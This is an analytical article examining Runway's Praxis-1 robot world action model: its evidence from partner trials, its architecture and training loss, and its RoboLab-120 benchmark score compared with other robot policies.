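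The final pair of clips bears most directly on the case for web video. Runway moved one policy from a studio with controlled light and a fixed rig to a kitchen with a domestic counter and mixed light, without retraining it. If this works reliably, it would be valuable, because Runway hopes to avoid the expense of collecting new demonstrations in every customer's kitchen. But the clips don't show whether the fine-tuning data already included kitchens, or whether the policy did worse in the kitchen than in the studio. Scores from twenty attempts in each room would have been more informative than additional clips.

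### Video with and without action data

NVIDIA had already run a better-controlled test of how far video pretraining goes. *Cosmos 3* (2026) compared two policies based on the same 16-billion-parameter model, Cosmos3-Nano. NVIDIA fine-tuned the first on DROID directly after general pretraining, which included no action data. It put the second through an intermediate stage of training on recorded actions from several sources, including robot arms, cars and people's tracked hand movements, then fine-tuned it on DROID with the same data, recipe and computation as the first.

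The researchers then tested both policies on RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks. The first policy succeeded 28.1% of the time and the second 36.8%. With ten attempts at each task, the 8.7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The second policy also did better than the first with more specific instructions (39.7% against 30.2%) and with vaguer ones (20.6% against 16.7%), although it did slightly worse when the instructions were vague and the tasks complex.

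This result counts against the idea that general video is now the only bottleneck. Both models had the same video pretraining, and the one trained on more action data did clearly better. NVIDIA later cited the result as evidence for the model's "architecture", but both policies have the same architecture, so that can't be right. The technical report credits the action data, which is much more plausible. Some of the gain may come from the extra stage of training, since the researchers matched only the final stage.

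The lower score also gives Runway's case some support. The leading VLA, π0.5, scored 28.0% on the same test, despite training on data from many robots before the DROID stage. A model with only general pretraining and DROID therefore matched it. In another test, on an unfamiliar robot setup, the advantage of prior action data mostly disappeared with more fine-tuning. After 500 training steps, the model with that data succeeded 24.6% of the time and the model without it never succeeded. After 2,000 steps, the figures were 97.4% and 95.2%. On fairly easy tasks, prior action data therefore seems mainly to shorten fine-tuning.

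### Coping with changed conditions

Runway's kitchen clip raises the question of whether policies based on video models generally cope better with new surroundings. Zhang, Li and colleagues at Huawei and the University of Toronto tested this in simulation for *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (2026). They took tasks the policies had learned and changed one thing at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the noise in the image, or the other objects on the table.

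On two-arm tasks, a WAM called LingBot-VA succeeded 74.2% of the time under these changes, against 58.6% for π0.5. On single-arm tasks, π0.5 came first with 85.7%, and the best WAM, Cosmos-Policy, reached 82.2%. The WAMs were again slower, taking at least 4.8 times as long.

LingBot-VA's success rate depended heavily on what changed. It succeeded in 92.1% of the original two-armed tasks, 89.0% under different lighting and 91.3% with different backgrounds, but only 28.9% when the camera moved and 36.2% when the robot started in a different position. If Praxis-1 behaves similarly, it might still work in a kitchen with unfamiliar light and countertops, but it might fail if the camera were mounted at a slightly different angle. Runway mentions the change of light in its clips but doesn't say whether the camera kept its position relative to the robot.

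Zhang and colleagues did not give the policies equal training data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of video. Cosmos-Policy is the most encouraging example for Runway. Its developers trained a pretrained video model directly on demonstrations of the test tasks, with no general robot training first, and it nearly matched π0.5. Most of the other WAMs were trained on a good deal of robot data as well as video, including 3,000 hours of robot data for GE-Act.

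Qihang Zhang, Lin Li and colleagues (2026) reject Runway's starting point. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, they argue that video generators designed for digital content are "inherently inadequate" for controlling robots, and they built LingBot-VA 2.0 for robots from the beginning. Runway's models began as tools for film-makers, so the criticism applies to them. But "inherently" is too strong, because the original LingBot-VA, which did well on the two-armed tasks, was built on Wan, an ordinary video generator. Its developers also trained it on 16,000 hours of robot data, more than 45 times as much as DROID contains.

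## Tests on three companies' robots before the release

The September announcement named Noble Machines, Standard Bots and Ultra as robot makers already running Praxis-1 on their own hardware. Their robots differ a lot from one another and from the Franka arm common in research, so they are a fair test of whether a policy built on web video can learn to control an unfamiliar robot. But published results exist for only one of the three companies, and they cover just 25 attempts.

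### The robots

Noble Machines makes a humanoid called Moby. Oitzman, an editor at The Robot Report, writes that the company designed it for work in manufacturing, logistics, construction, energy and the semiconductor industry, especially the most physically demanding and hazardous jobs. It is meant to handle varying loads and unpredictable surroundings. Runway describes Noble Machines' robot only as a legged humanoid, presumably Moby.

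Unlike a bolted-down arm, a humanoid lifting a plank has to use the rest of its body to offset the weight, or it will fall forward. Many humanoids leave balance to a separate controller while the policy moves the arms. Runway hasn't said whether Praxis-1 controlled Moby's legs. The caption on its September clip reads "Bimanual manipulation", so the two arms are the only part that Praxis-1 certainly moved.

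Standard Bots makes industrial robot arms on Long Island. *Standard Bots hits $1bn valuation in $200M robotics raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that General Catalyst led the investment, which was meant to expand the factory. The company presents its robots as "AI-native" (Begg, 2026, *Standard Bots Pitches Automation Playbook at Automate 2026*). Its RO1 is a collaborative robot, a type designed to work near people. Standard Bots' *The most advanced robots in 2026* says the RO1 is intended for small and mid-sized businesses. In Runway's clip, the RO1 pours from a can.

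The RO1 has one arm with six joints, the minimum for putting a gripper at any position and angle within reach, because position and orientation each take three numbers. The Franka arm has a seventh joint, so its elbow can swing while its hand stays still. This gives it infinitely many postures for a given grasp, while the RO1 usually has only a few. A policy that learned to grasp a can with a Franka therefore can't send the same joint angles to an RO1.

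Ultra is a Brooklyn company whose OP1 Operator packs, sorts and assembles orders in warehouses for a monthly fee. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Ultra's $62M Bet* (2026), the robot has two arms, grippers shaped like forklift prongs and a ten-foot reach. It plugs into a standard US wall socket and runs for up to 24 hours a day. Ultra's robots had packed more than 500,000 orders by two weeks after Runway announced Praxis-1, so they probably packed nearly all of them using other software.

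Runway's caption for Ultra's robot, the OP1, is "Mobile base", whereas Nexithon Technologies calls it stationary. Perhaps staff can wheel it to a new spot, or the caption may be wrong. In November Runway called it a dual-arm warehouse robot and didn't mention a base. Neither post says which task Praxis-1 performed on it. Le Fil Robotique mentions that Praxis-1's training tasks ranged from lifting cans to packing gift bags. Packing gift bags sounds close to Ultra's business, but the article doesn't connect the two.

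Runway also gave no details of the cameras on any of the three robots. The number and position of the cameras could matter a great deal, because LingBot-VA often failed once the camera moved.

### One checkpoint, three policies

Runway says that "a single Praxis-1 checkpoint" adapted to its partners' robots with light fine-tuning. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, so every partner started from the same weights, and fine-tuning then produced a separate version for each robot.

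To adapt the checkpoint to the RO1, a developer first has to match the robot's cameras and joint sensors to the model's inputs, and the model's outputs to the robot's controls. An arm with six joints and a gripper takes seven numbers per step, and a robot with two such arms takes fourteen. The developer then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations from the RO1. The model has to learn the arm's commands and also what the arm looks like, so that its predicted video shows the right robot. Much of what it has already learned about objects should carry over, because a can tips and a plank slides in much the same way whichever robot is holding it.

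The result is a policy for the RO1. The OP1 and the humanoid each need their own demonstrations and round of training, though all three policies have the same starting point.

A single model that controlled all three robots without further training would be a much greater achievement. It would have to identify which robot it was controlling and send commands in the right format, either because it had already been trained on all three or because it could infer how an unfamiliar one moves. Runway states on its robotics page that the checkpoint "adapts to new embodiments with fine-tuning". This is a more careful claim than the September promise of a policy that works "across any embodiment", which could easily give the impression that Praxis-1 needs no further training for a new robot.

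Other developers also train on the robots they intend to use. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a vision-language-action model that learned from more than 100,000 hours of recordings made with UMI, a handheld gripper. Xiaomi then trained it further on several kinds of robot together. The paper claims that the finished model can do various tasks straight away in unfamiliar places, but this claim doesn't extend to unfamiliar robots.

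1X needed several stages of training to fit a 14-billion-parameter video model to a single type of robot, its humanoid NEO. The first stage used 900 hours of first-person video to teach the model general ways of handling objects. 1X also uses a separate inverse dynamics model, which helps filter out predictions that NEO's body couldn't carry out.

The need for fine-tuning may not matter much to a robot maker if it takes little work. A company with one kind of robot needs only one adapted version, but a company with a mixed fleet has to record data, train and test for each type, and probably repeat much of that whenever Runway releases a new base model. Runway hasn't said how many hours of data, how many training steps or how much computing time the "light" fine-tuning took for the three robots. It also hasn't said who did the work. Runway fine-tuned its earlier policy product for each customer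 itself, and if its engineers did the same for these partners, an outside team may find the process harder.

### The plank trial

The one detailed result comes from Noble Machines. It appeared in a Robot Report article that two short pieces summarise. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), Praxis-1 learned from half an hour of examples to pick up wooden planks one at a time and place them in a container, and succeeded in all 15 trials. It was then given a disordered pile of planks that it had not seen before, and emptied it in 6 of 10 trials.

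O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, also reports the thirty minutes of examples and the six-in-ten figure, and attributes both to Runway. He doesn't mention the 15 out of 15, which comes from a Le Fil Robotique summary written by software and published without a human check, so that figure is slightly less certain than the other two. Both pieces draw on the same article, so their agreement makes it more likely that they report the article correctly, but it isn't additional evidence for the trial itself.

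Half an hour is very little data. If each example took 17 seconds, the average in DROID, the robot learned from about 105 of them, which one operator could record in a day. However, NVIDIA's team moved DreamZero to a new two-armed robot with the same amount. It's unclear whether Praxis-1 received any other data from Noble's robot. If it had already learned to control the humanoid's arms in an earlier round of training, it only had to learn about planks from the half hour.

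Fifteen successes in a row are compatible with a fairly unreliable robot. If the true chance of success is *p*, the chance of 15 straight successes is *p*¹⁵. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 2.5% of the time:

*p¹⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/15) ≈ 0.78*

The interval for the robot's success rate therefore runs from about 78% to 100%. Noble Machines would need about 370 successes in a row to raise the lower end to 99%.

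For the disordered pile, where the robot succeeded in six of ten attempts, the same method gives an interval from about 26% to 88%. A robot with a true success rate of 26% would succeed six or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, and one with a rate of 88% would succeed six or fewer times in 2.5% of them. A hundred attempts with the same proportion of successes would have narrowed the interval to roughly 50% to 70%. Both intervals are valid only if the attempts were independent and Runway reported all of them. If Runway reported only the best of several sessions, the true rates could be lower.

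The robot's lower success rate with the disordered pile is probably not due to chance. Four of the 25 attempts across the two tests failed, all of them with that pile. If the robot had been equally likely to fail in either test, all four failures would have happened with the disordered pile only 1.7% of the time.

The second test used unfamiliar planks, but it was also harder in at least two other ways, since the pile was disordered and the robot had to empty it. If the pile had five planks and one mistake spoiled the attempt, a robot that handled each plank correctly 90% of the time would clear the pile 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With ten planks, 95% per plank would give 60%. The robot may therefore have been nearly as good with each unfamiliar plank as with the familiar ones. Neither summary includes the number of planks or whether the robot could try again after dropping one, so the six-in-ten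 result isn't enough to tell whether the failures came from the unfamiliar planks or from the harder task.

The second test is still the more useful one. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* warns that most robot demonstrations show a system fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and that nobody should assume the skill transfers unless the developer shows that it does. In this test, Runway reported the results, including failures, when the planks and their arrangement changed. That is better practice than showing only successes, as its September clips did.

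Neither score has a baseline. Planks are rigid, and picking them up one at a time may be easy enough for another policy to learn from the same half hour of demonstrations. Runway would have had a strong argument for video pretraining if π0.5 had managed only five out of 15, but little evidence for it if π0.5 had also scored 15. The comparison would have required only another round of fine-tuning and 25 more attempts, with no new demonstrations.

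The trial also lacks cycle times, as Le Fil Robotique points out. Runway played its September clips of the humanoid and the RO1 at double speed and labelled them as such, but each clip shows the pace of one attempt at most. Epoch AI says robots are typically three to ten times slower than people and argues that long hours can make up for this. Over its 24-hour day, the OP1 would do as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift if it worked at a third of human speed, but only 2.4 hours' worth of a person's work at a tenth.

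The summaries also don't mention human interventions. An attempt in which someone straightened a slipping plank could count as a success or a failure, depending on the rules. A company that wants to run the robot unattended overnight would need to know how often someone had to step in.

### Efficacy and safety

Runway wrote in September that the partner tests were meant to ensure "both efficacy and safety". The plank trial gives some evidence of efficacy on one robot. Neither the announcement nor the release post reports a safety result or any gap found in the tests.

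Success rates are a poor substitute for safety results, because every failure counts the same. In the four failed attempts with the disordered pile, the humanoid might have left a plank behind or dropped one on somebody's foot. A useful safety report would have described what the robot did each time it failed, how hard it pushed when it hit something unexpected, and how it reacted when a person walked into its path.

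The risks also depend on the machine. Operators can usually stop a fixed arm by cutting the power, since brakes hold its joints in place. A legged humanoid carrying a plank may collapse if they cut its power. The RO1 is meant to work near people, so limits on its force and speed matter more than they would for a robot behind a fence. The robot's own control system normally enforces such limits whatever policy is running, so a partner could have tested Praxis-1 safely without learning much about how safe the policy is by itself. Runway doesn't say which safeguards were active.

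Results from Standard Bots and Ultra would have helped answer both questions, but Runway published no trial counts for either. Its two posts quote nobody from the three companies, and Le Fil Robotique noted in October that the partners' feedback had come through Runway. It describes the plank trial as a pilot and found no date for commercial use. Ultra is best placed to run a more convincing test because it already packs orders for paying customers. It could run Praxis-1 and its existing software on the same orders for a week and compare how many parcels each packed, how many mistakes each made and how often a person had to help.

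## How the model released on 11 November 2026 works

When Runway released the weights, it also published its first account of how Praxis-1 works. In that account, a video model with 27 billion parameters predicts the near future in short chunks, and a small network called the action expert uses the video model's internal state to compute how the robot should move.

In its release post, Runway doesn't say how long a chunk is, how much of the network runs at once, or how much robot data it used in training. Developers can find some of this in the released weights and code, but they can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on.

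### One control cycle

According to Runway, the model takes in camera images, the robot's state and an instruction, and outputs actions, as other robot policies do. In one of the November clips, a robot arm follows the instruction "Place the white mug upside down on the yellow tray".

Runway calls the network in between a diffusion transformer. Such a network normally works on tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a small patch of an image or a piece of a word. A separate network first compresses the images so that there are fewer tokens to process. The video to be generated starts as tokens of random noise. All the tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer every token can take in information from others through a mechanism called attention. The noisy tokens gradually come to reflect the mug in the present image and the words "upside down".

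The lists of numbers inside these layers are the internal state. Early on, they may already contain a rough plan in which the gripper closes on the mug, lifts it and turns it over, although the plan is not yet a watchable video. The action expert uses these numbers to compute an action chunk. For example, if the mug turns over in the predicted video, the commands have to rotate the gripper half a turn. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras take new images and the cycle starts again.

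The action expert can be small because it has far less to produce than the video model. A 48-step chunk like DreamZero's would contain 336 numbers for an arm that takes seven per step, while a single colour image of 640 by 360 pixels contains 691,200 before compression. Runway says the video model and Praxis-1 as a whole each have 27 billion parameters, so the action expert probably adds no more than about a billion.

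An action network can be given access to the video model's state in several ways. In LingBot-VA, the policy that did well on two-armed tasks but often failed when the camera moved, a video stream and an action stream share 30 transformer blocks, according to Hugging Face's *LingBot-VA*. NVIDIA's survey uses the term "mixture of transformers" for designs that connect a video transformer and an action transformer in this way. Runway's description of a small expert beside a large video model would fit such a design, but would also fit a simpler one in which information flows only from the video model to the action expert.

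### Joint prediction

Runway confirms that Praxis-1 predicts video and actions together, which NVIDIA's survey calls joint prediction. The survey defines it as one policy π that receives the present observation *oₜ* and the instruction *l* and returns the next *k* observations along with *k* actions:

*(oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁) ~ π( · | oₜ, l )*

For Praxis-1, *oₜ* would include the robot's state as well as the camera images. The actions start one step before the predicted observations because each action leads to the next observation.

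Predicting the video and the actions together keeps them consistent. Suppose half the demonstrations show a robot picking up a mug by the handle and half by the rim. If a model generated the video and the actions independently, they would disagree half the time, and the arm might reach for the rim while the video showed a grip on the handle. A joint model can learn which actions go with which video.

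The survey's formula uses only the current observation, which sometimes isn't enough. In another of Runway's clips, the robot has to put a purple comb into a bag. Once the comb is inside, a single image may not show whether the robot has finished or has yet to find the comb. Some policies therefore keep earlier frames too. Runway doesn't say in the release post how many past frames Praxis-1 uses, if any.

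### The training loss

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's predictions are, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Runway's description of Praxis-1 as a diffusion transformer doesn't fix the exact loss. The usual choice in recent video models is flow matching, the method that DreamZero uses. For video and actions together, a standard version is

*L = E [ ‖v(xₛ, yₛ, s, c) − (x − ε)‖² + λ ‖u(xₛ, yₛ, s, c) − (y − η)‖² ]*

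*where xₛ = s·x + (1 − s)·ε and yₛ = s·y + (1 − s)·η*

Here *x* is the compressed video of what happened next in a recording, and *y* is the recorded action chunk. The symbols ε and η stand for random noise of the same sizes as *x* and *y*. The number *s* sets the blend, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data. The network receives the blended versions, *xₛ* and *yₛ*, along with *c*, which is everything known at the start (the present images, the robot's state and the instruction). Its outputs, *v* and *u*, predict the two directions from noise to clean data. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared errors, λ sets how much the actions count relative to the video, and E is the average over many recordings, noise samples and values of *s*.

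Suppose one number in the action chunk has a recorded value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and *s* is 0.25. The network receives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network predicts 1.0, the squared error is 0.04. If it predicts 1.2, the computer can go the remaining three quarters of the way and reach −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the recorded value.

When the robot is running, there is no recorded value, and several answers may be reasonable. Suppose one mug is on the left, at −1, another is on the right, at +1, and the instruction doesn't specify which one. The loss is smallest when the network predicts the average direction, so a single step from pure noise would end at 0, and the gripper would close on the empty space between the mugs. With several small steps, the first moves the value slightly to one side, and later predictions favour that side.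 This is why diffusion models usually need more than one step, and each step takes time.

Web video has no motor commands, so it can train only the first term of the loss, while the second needs recordings from robots. A developer can therefore train the video part on a vast collection and the action part on a much smaller one. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA used more than 40 times as many videos as action samples. A developer also has to choose λ carefully, because a chunk of video contains many more numbers than a chunk of actions and could otherwise dominate the loss.

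### The mixture of experts

Runway also describes Praxis-1 as a "mixture-of-experts" model. These experts, which are different from the action expert, are alternative sets of weights within a network. A model can have many parameters but use only some of these sets in each calculation.

In language models, a layer may contain dozens of small networks, called experts, and a router usually picks a few of them for each token. A token showing the rim of a mug might go through different experts from one showing a tray. Some robot models use this method to reduce the computation in each control cycle.

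Other video models choose which transformer to use by noise level. Wan 2.2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has two transformers of about 14 billion parameters each. According to NVIDIA's *Wan 2.2 T2V-A14B*, one handles the early, noisy steps and the other the later, cleaner ones. By default, the model switches between them at 87.5% of the maximum noise level. The first transformer can then focus on the rough layout of the scene and the second on details. The DeepLearning.AI article *Mixture of Video Experts* gives the model's total as 27 billion parameters, with 14 billion active at once.

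Runway doesn't say in the release post which method Praxis-1 uses or how many of its 27 billion parameters are active. The answer makes a big difference to its speed. A transformer needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose a chunk has 2,000 tokens and takes four steps, and a processor manages 400 trillion operations a second. With 14 billion active parameters, the calculation takes about 0.56 seconds:

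*2 × 14 billion × 2,000 × 4 / 400 trillion ≈ 0.56 s*

With 3 billion parameters active, which might be the case if experts are chosen for each token, it would take 0.12 seconds. These numbers are only illustrative and leave out the time needed for attention, but they show why the total of 27 billion parameters is a poor guide to how quickly a robot can react. The total matters more for memory, because the computer normally has to keep all the experts there.

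### The base model

Wan 2.2 and Praxis-1 are both mixtures of experts with 27 billion parameters, so Praxis-1 may be built on Wan, as LingBot-VA and DreamZero are. Wan 2.2's licence would have allowed this.

Runway's statements suggest that Praxis-1 is not built on a Chinese model. In September Runway wrote that Praxis-1 uses the same large-scale video pretraining as its general world models, and the subtitle of its technical post, *Praxis-1*, refers to "Runway's video pretraining". Those world models come from Gen-4.5, whose size Runway hasn't disclosed. A Chinese base would also fit poorly with Runway's argument that robotics needs open American models. The shared parameter count is probably a coincidence, though Runway could settle the question by naming the base model.

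Outsiders can check whether Praxis-1 came from Wan 2.2 by comparing the two models' weights. Fine-tuning usually leaves weights fairly close to their starting values, so if Praxis-1 was fine-tuned from Wan 2.2, many of its layers should have the same shapes as Wan's and similar weights.

Runway runs a larger video model than the one in Praxis-1. Its Characters product, which generates talking characters, uses a video model with 57 billion parameters, according to gen-ai.news' *Real-Time Video at Batch Size One* (2026).

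### Training stages

Runway's descriptions suggest that it trained the model in at least three stages. It first pretrained a model on a very large amount of general video. It then turned this model into one that predicts the future in short chunks and added the action expert. Finally, it fine-tuned separate copies for particular robots, including one on DROID for the benchmark and others for its partners. The order of steps in the second stage isn't clear, and Runway may have divided that stage further.

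The second stage is needed because a robot's policy must continue from what the cameras have just recorded, whereas an ordinary video model generates a whole clip at once. Runway had already made a similar change for GWM-1, and that experience is useful because the conversion can damage some of what the model learned in pretraining.

The general version of Praxis-1 very likely learned from some robot data before any partner received it. Runway writes that one robot in its tests, Google's RT-1, "never appeared in its training data", which would be an odd remark if the data included no robots. Runway does not state in the release post how many hours of robot recordings it used, how many kinds of robot they covered or whether they included actions as well as video. Without these details, readers cannot tell how much of Praxis-1's skill comes from web video and how much from robot data, which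 is the main question about Runway's approach.

*OpenWAM*, a Stanford project, gives some idea of how much this middle stage can matter. Its developers started with a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, which had been pretrained on general video. They trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot video and adapted it to predict forward in time, then added an action expert. On LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks, the extra training raised the success rate from 68.4% to 97.8% when the model generated video first and actions second. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the robot video from that of the new way of predicting.

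### Chunk length and control rate

Runway describes the chunks only as "short". Their length matters because the robot may be acting on old images until the chunk ends. If a gripper moves at 20 cm a second and carries out a whole 1.6-second chunk, as long as DreamZero's would be, it travels 32 cm before new images can change its course. With a 0.4-second chunk, it travels 8 cm, but the computer has to produce chunks four times as often. Short chunks also make prediction easier, since errors have less time to grow. 1X, which makes humanoid robots, notes that predictions from learned models of this kind get worse quickly as they reach further ahead.

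A policy produces chunks at a different rate than the motors receive commands. DreamZero's fastest version computes nearly seven chunks a second, while the motors receive 30 commands a second. *World Model Support* (2026), a proposal from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running AI models, also gives seven a second as the upper limit for a group of policies that included DreamZero, LingBot-VA and OpenVLA.

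Runway did not include either rate for Praxis-1 in its release post. The command rate may well depend on the robot, since Runway set the control frequency and the format of the robot's state separately for each customer of its earlier policy product. A developer who fine-tunes Praxis-1 on recordings made at 15 commands a second would normally get a policy that works at that rate.

Runway has experience running large video models quickly. Characters generates 24 frames a second during a live conversation, and in November Runway reduced the hardware it needs from eight H100 processors to four. Characters processes one request at a time, as a robot's computer usually must, so it can't save work by combining requests from many users. But four data centre processors are a lot for one robot, so this doesn't show how fast Praxis-1 runs on a smaller machine.

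The more obvious way to save time is to use a smaller model. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes an open world action model with 7 billion parameters, released eight days before Runway announced Praxis-1. The company reports that the model runs up to 3.95 times as fast as the previous best open model, which was more than twice its size. Praxis-1 is almost four times as large, but if only a quarter of its parameters are active at once, the two models might need similar amounts of computation per token.

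### Finishing the video first, or stopping early

Developers can connect a good video model to a robot in several ways. The most direct is to generate the whole video and then infer the actions from it, as 1X does with its humanoid, NEO. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes a world model that takes a starting frame and a text instruction and generates the frames that follow. A separate inverse dynamics model then infers which movements would produce those frames, and the robot carries them out.

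The advantage is that the two parts can improve separately. The video model can learn from footage without action labels, and the inverse dynamics model doesn't need information about the task, because the same wrist movement turns over a mug or a bowl. In one experiment, *OpenWAM* adapted only the video model to a new task and left the inverse dynamics model unchanged.

The disadvantage is that the robot has to wait for the video. As an extreme case, vLLM's *Cosmos3 Super* lists about 55 seconds for a 50-step video on eight H200 processors, and about three minutes on two. Those times are for a full clip from a large model with no special effort to make it fast. A robot needs a much shorter video at lower quality, but each step still adds computation.

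*mimic-video* avoids much of this work by having the video model remove only some of the noise. A separate action decoder then uses the unfinished plan inside the network to produce the movements. An unfinished plan can be enough because a robot mainly needs to know where things will go, not the texture of the tray or the reflections on the mug. The decoder has to learn to work with noisy plans, so training such a design uses separate noise levels for video and actions, unlike the formula above, where both share *s*.

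Some models generate no video while the robot is running. FastWAM learns to predict video in training but then predicts actions directly, according to Hugging Face's *FastWAM*. If such a policy works as well as one that generates video, most of the benefit of video comes from training, and the robot's computer can skip the heavy computation of generating it.

The table below illustrates the differences in delay with made-up but plausible numbers. In this example, one pass through the large video network takes 100 milliseconds and one through the action network takes 5. Finishing either the video or the actions takes 16 steps, except that the inverse dynamics model needs only one.

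| Design | Passes before the robot moves | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole video first, then actions | 16 large, 1 small | 1.6 s |
| Video and actions together, to the end | 16 large, 16 small | 1.7 s |
| Actions from a partly denoised video | 4 large, 16 small | 0.5 s |
| No video while running | 1 large, 16 small | 0.2 s |

Joint prediction doesn't save time by itself. Developers have to reduce the number of steps or make each one faster, as NVIDIA's team did with DreamZero.

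Praxis-1 is hard to place in this table. Runway writes that it predicts both the scene and the motion each time the robot acts, which sounds like the second row. But an action expert that uses the video model's state before the prediction is finished could also let the video model stop early, as in the third row. The released code should show how many steps the video model takes before the robot moves.

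### When the predicted video is wrong

DreamZero's arm usually followed its predicted video even when the video was wrong. Praxis-1 could have the same problem because its action expert depends on the video model, though the harm a bad prediction does varies with the design.

If the video comes first, the inverse dynamics model has to produce commands for whatever the frames show. If they show the mug sliding into the gripper without anything touching it, no command would make that happen, so its output may be close to arbitrary. 1X averages the inverse dynamics model's outputs over several noise samples and overlapping stretches of video, which makes the movement smoother but can't correct a mistake in the video. *OpenWAM* also trains dynamics models on counterfactual examples, which show what happens after actions that a good demonstrator wouldn't choose. This should help when the video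 departs from the usual demonstrations, but the robot still couldn't reproduce a physically impossible event.

Stopping early avoids mistakes that appear only in the fine details, such as a gripper that grows extra fingers in the last few steps. But the unfinished plan may be too vague for delicate work, showing the mug turning over but not exactly where the handle ends up. The action network can still get the mug's current position from the present camera images, which are sharp. Stopping early doesn't help if the rough plan is wrong, for instance if it shows the mug moving to the wrong tray.

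In some joint prediction designs, information can also flow from the actions to the video, which may keep the video closer to what the arm can do. But if the robot data is limited, the video and the actions may match each other but follow the same bad plan.

New camera images limit the effect of mistakes in all these designs. LingBot-VA, like DreamZero, receives real observations after each chunk, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0*. The images help less if the same mistake recurs in every cycle, or if the robot has already knocked the mug onto the floor.

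The success bias that Runway found in Gen-4.5 is a fault in a simulator but partly desirable in a policy, because the robot should aim for a future in which the mug ends up on the tray. The danger is that the model predicts a success the robot can't reproduce. A policy trained on enough real robot recordings may learn to avoid such predictions, which is another reason the missing figure for Praxis-1's robot data matters.

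Predicted video can help developers find out why a robot failed. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software, lets users save LingBot-VA's predicted video. If the video wrongly shows the mug landing the right way up, the fault lies in the video model. If the video is correct but the arm misses the mug, the fault is more likely in the action part or the robot's calibration. FastWAM leaves no such record because it skips the video.

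## How Praxis-1 scores against other robot models

Runway fine-tuned a copy of Praxis-1 on DROID for RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's simulated benchmark. This version succeeded in 555 of 1,200 attempts, or 46.2%. On 5 December 2026, that was the highest score of any world action model on NVIDIA's public leaderboard and the fifth highest overall. It led the next world action model, FLUX 3 Action, by a small margin that came entirely from the harder tasks.

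### How RoboLab-120 works

Many simulated benchmarks let developers train a policy in the same simulator used to test it, so a high score may only mean that the policy has memorised the set-up. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli et al., 2026) avoids this by testing policies that were fine-tuned on DROID's real recordings and never trained in the simulator. Like DROID's robot, the simulated one has a Franka arm, a two-fingered gripper, one camera on the wrist and another beside the table.

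All 120 tasks involve picking things up and putting them somewhere, for example "Put the small red cup in the bin". Yang and colleagues grade them with a simple formula:

*difficulty = number of subtasks + weight of the hardest skill*

The weight is 0 for recognising an object, 1 for spatial reasoning, 2 for procedures such as stacking, and 3 for dynamic tasks such as turning objects over. A task is simple if it scores up to 2, moderate at 3 or 4, and complex at 5 or more. Putting one cup in a bin therefore scores 1, while a task with two subtasks, including turning a mug upright, scores 5. The leaderboard has 64 simple tasks, 39 moderate and 17 complex. Most policies attempt each task ten times.

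An attempt succeeds if the objects end up in the right places, regardless of what else the robot does. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes a policy that passed by putting all the plastic bottles in a bin, as instructed, even though it also put in an orange.

Many of the tasks are unlike those in the policies' training data. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026) counts a task as covered by DROID if at least 100 of the dataset's episodes match it, leaving out tasks that depend on things like counting, sorting or comparing sizes. By this measure, DROID covers only 31 of the 120 tasks.

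Yang and colleagues also checked whether policies rank in the same order in the simulator as on real robots. They compared RoboLab-120 scores with results from RoboArena, the benchmark on real arms that Runway used to check its own simulator. The order was identical, but only four policies had scores on both. Four policies can be ordered 24 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The top two were far apart, with π0.5 succeeding 28.0% of the time and the runner-up 15.5%, and none of the four was a world action model. As with Runway's own simulator, the match is better evidence for large gaps between policies than for a gap of three points.

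The benchmark covers rigid objects on a table and leaves out cloth, cables and bags. In September, Runway chose cloth as one of four cases to show what Praxis-1 could do and other policies couldn't, so the benchmark doesn't test that claim. The main test also keeps the cameras where DROID's were. In a separate experiment on two easy tasks, π0.5 succeeded at least 90% of the time under changed lighting but only 60% when Yang and colleagues moved the wrist camera.

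### The leaderboard on 5 December

The table lists the seven best entries and four others that are useful for comparison.

| Model | Type on the leaderboard | Parameters | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMP1 | Agentic language model | not listed | 86.0% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Agentic language model | not listed | 57.1% |
| Lakeside | LWM | 5 billion | 51.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% |
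| Praxis-1 | WAM | 27.3 billion | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| Cosmic | TAMP+FM | about 350 million | 42.3% |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | VLA | 6 billion | 39.9% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | WAM | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | WAM | 14 billion | 25.7% |

The two leading entries are a different kind of system from Praxis-1. They are labelled "agentic", which presumably means that a language model works through the task in stages, checking the result of each before choosing the next. AMP1 also receives depth measurements, which give the distance to each point in the scene and help greatly with grasping, while Praxis-1 has to judge distance from colour images. SenseNova-RoboRSI also has an input that Praxis-1 lacks. The comparison is therefore unfair to Praxis-1 as a test of model design, but a warehouse that needs parcels packed will care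 more about the gap between 86.0% and 46.2%.

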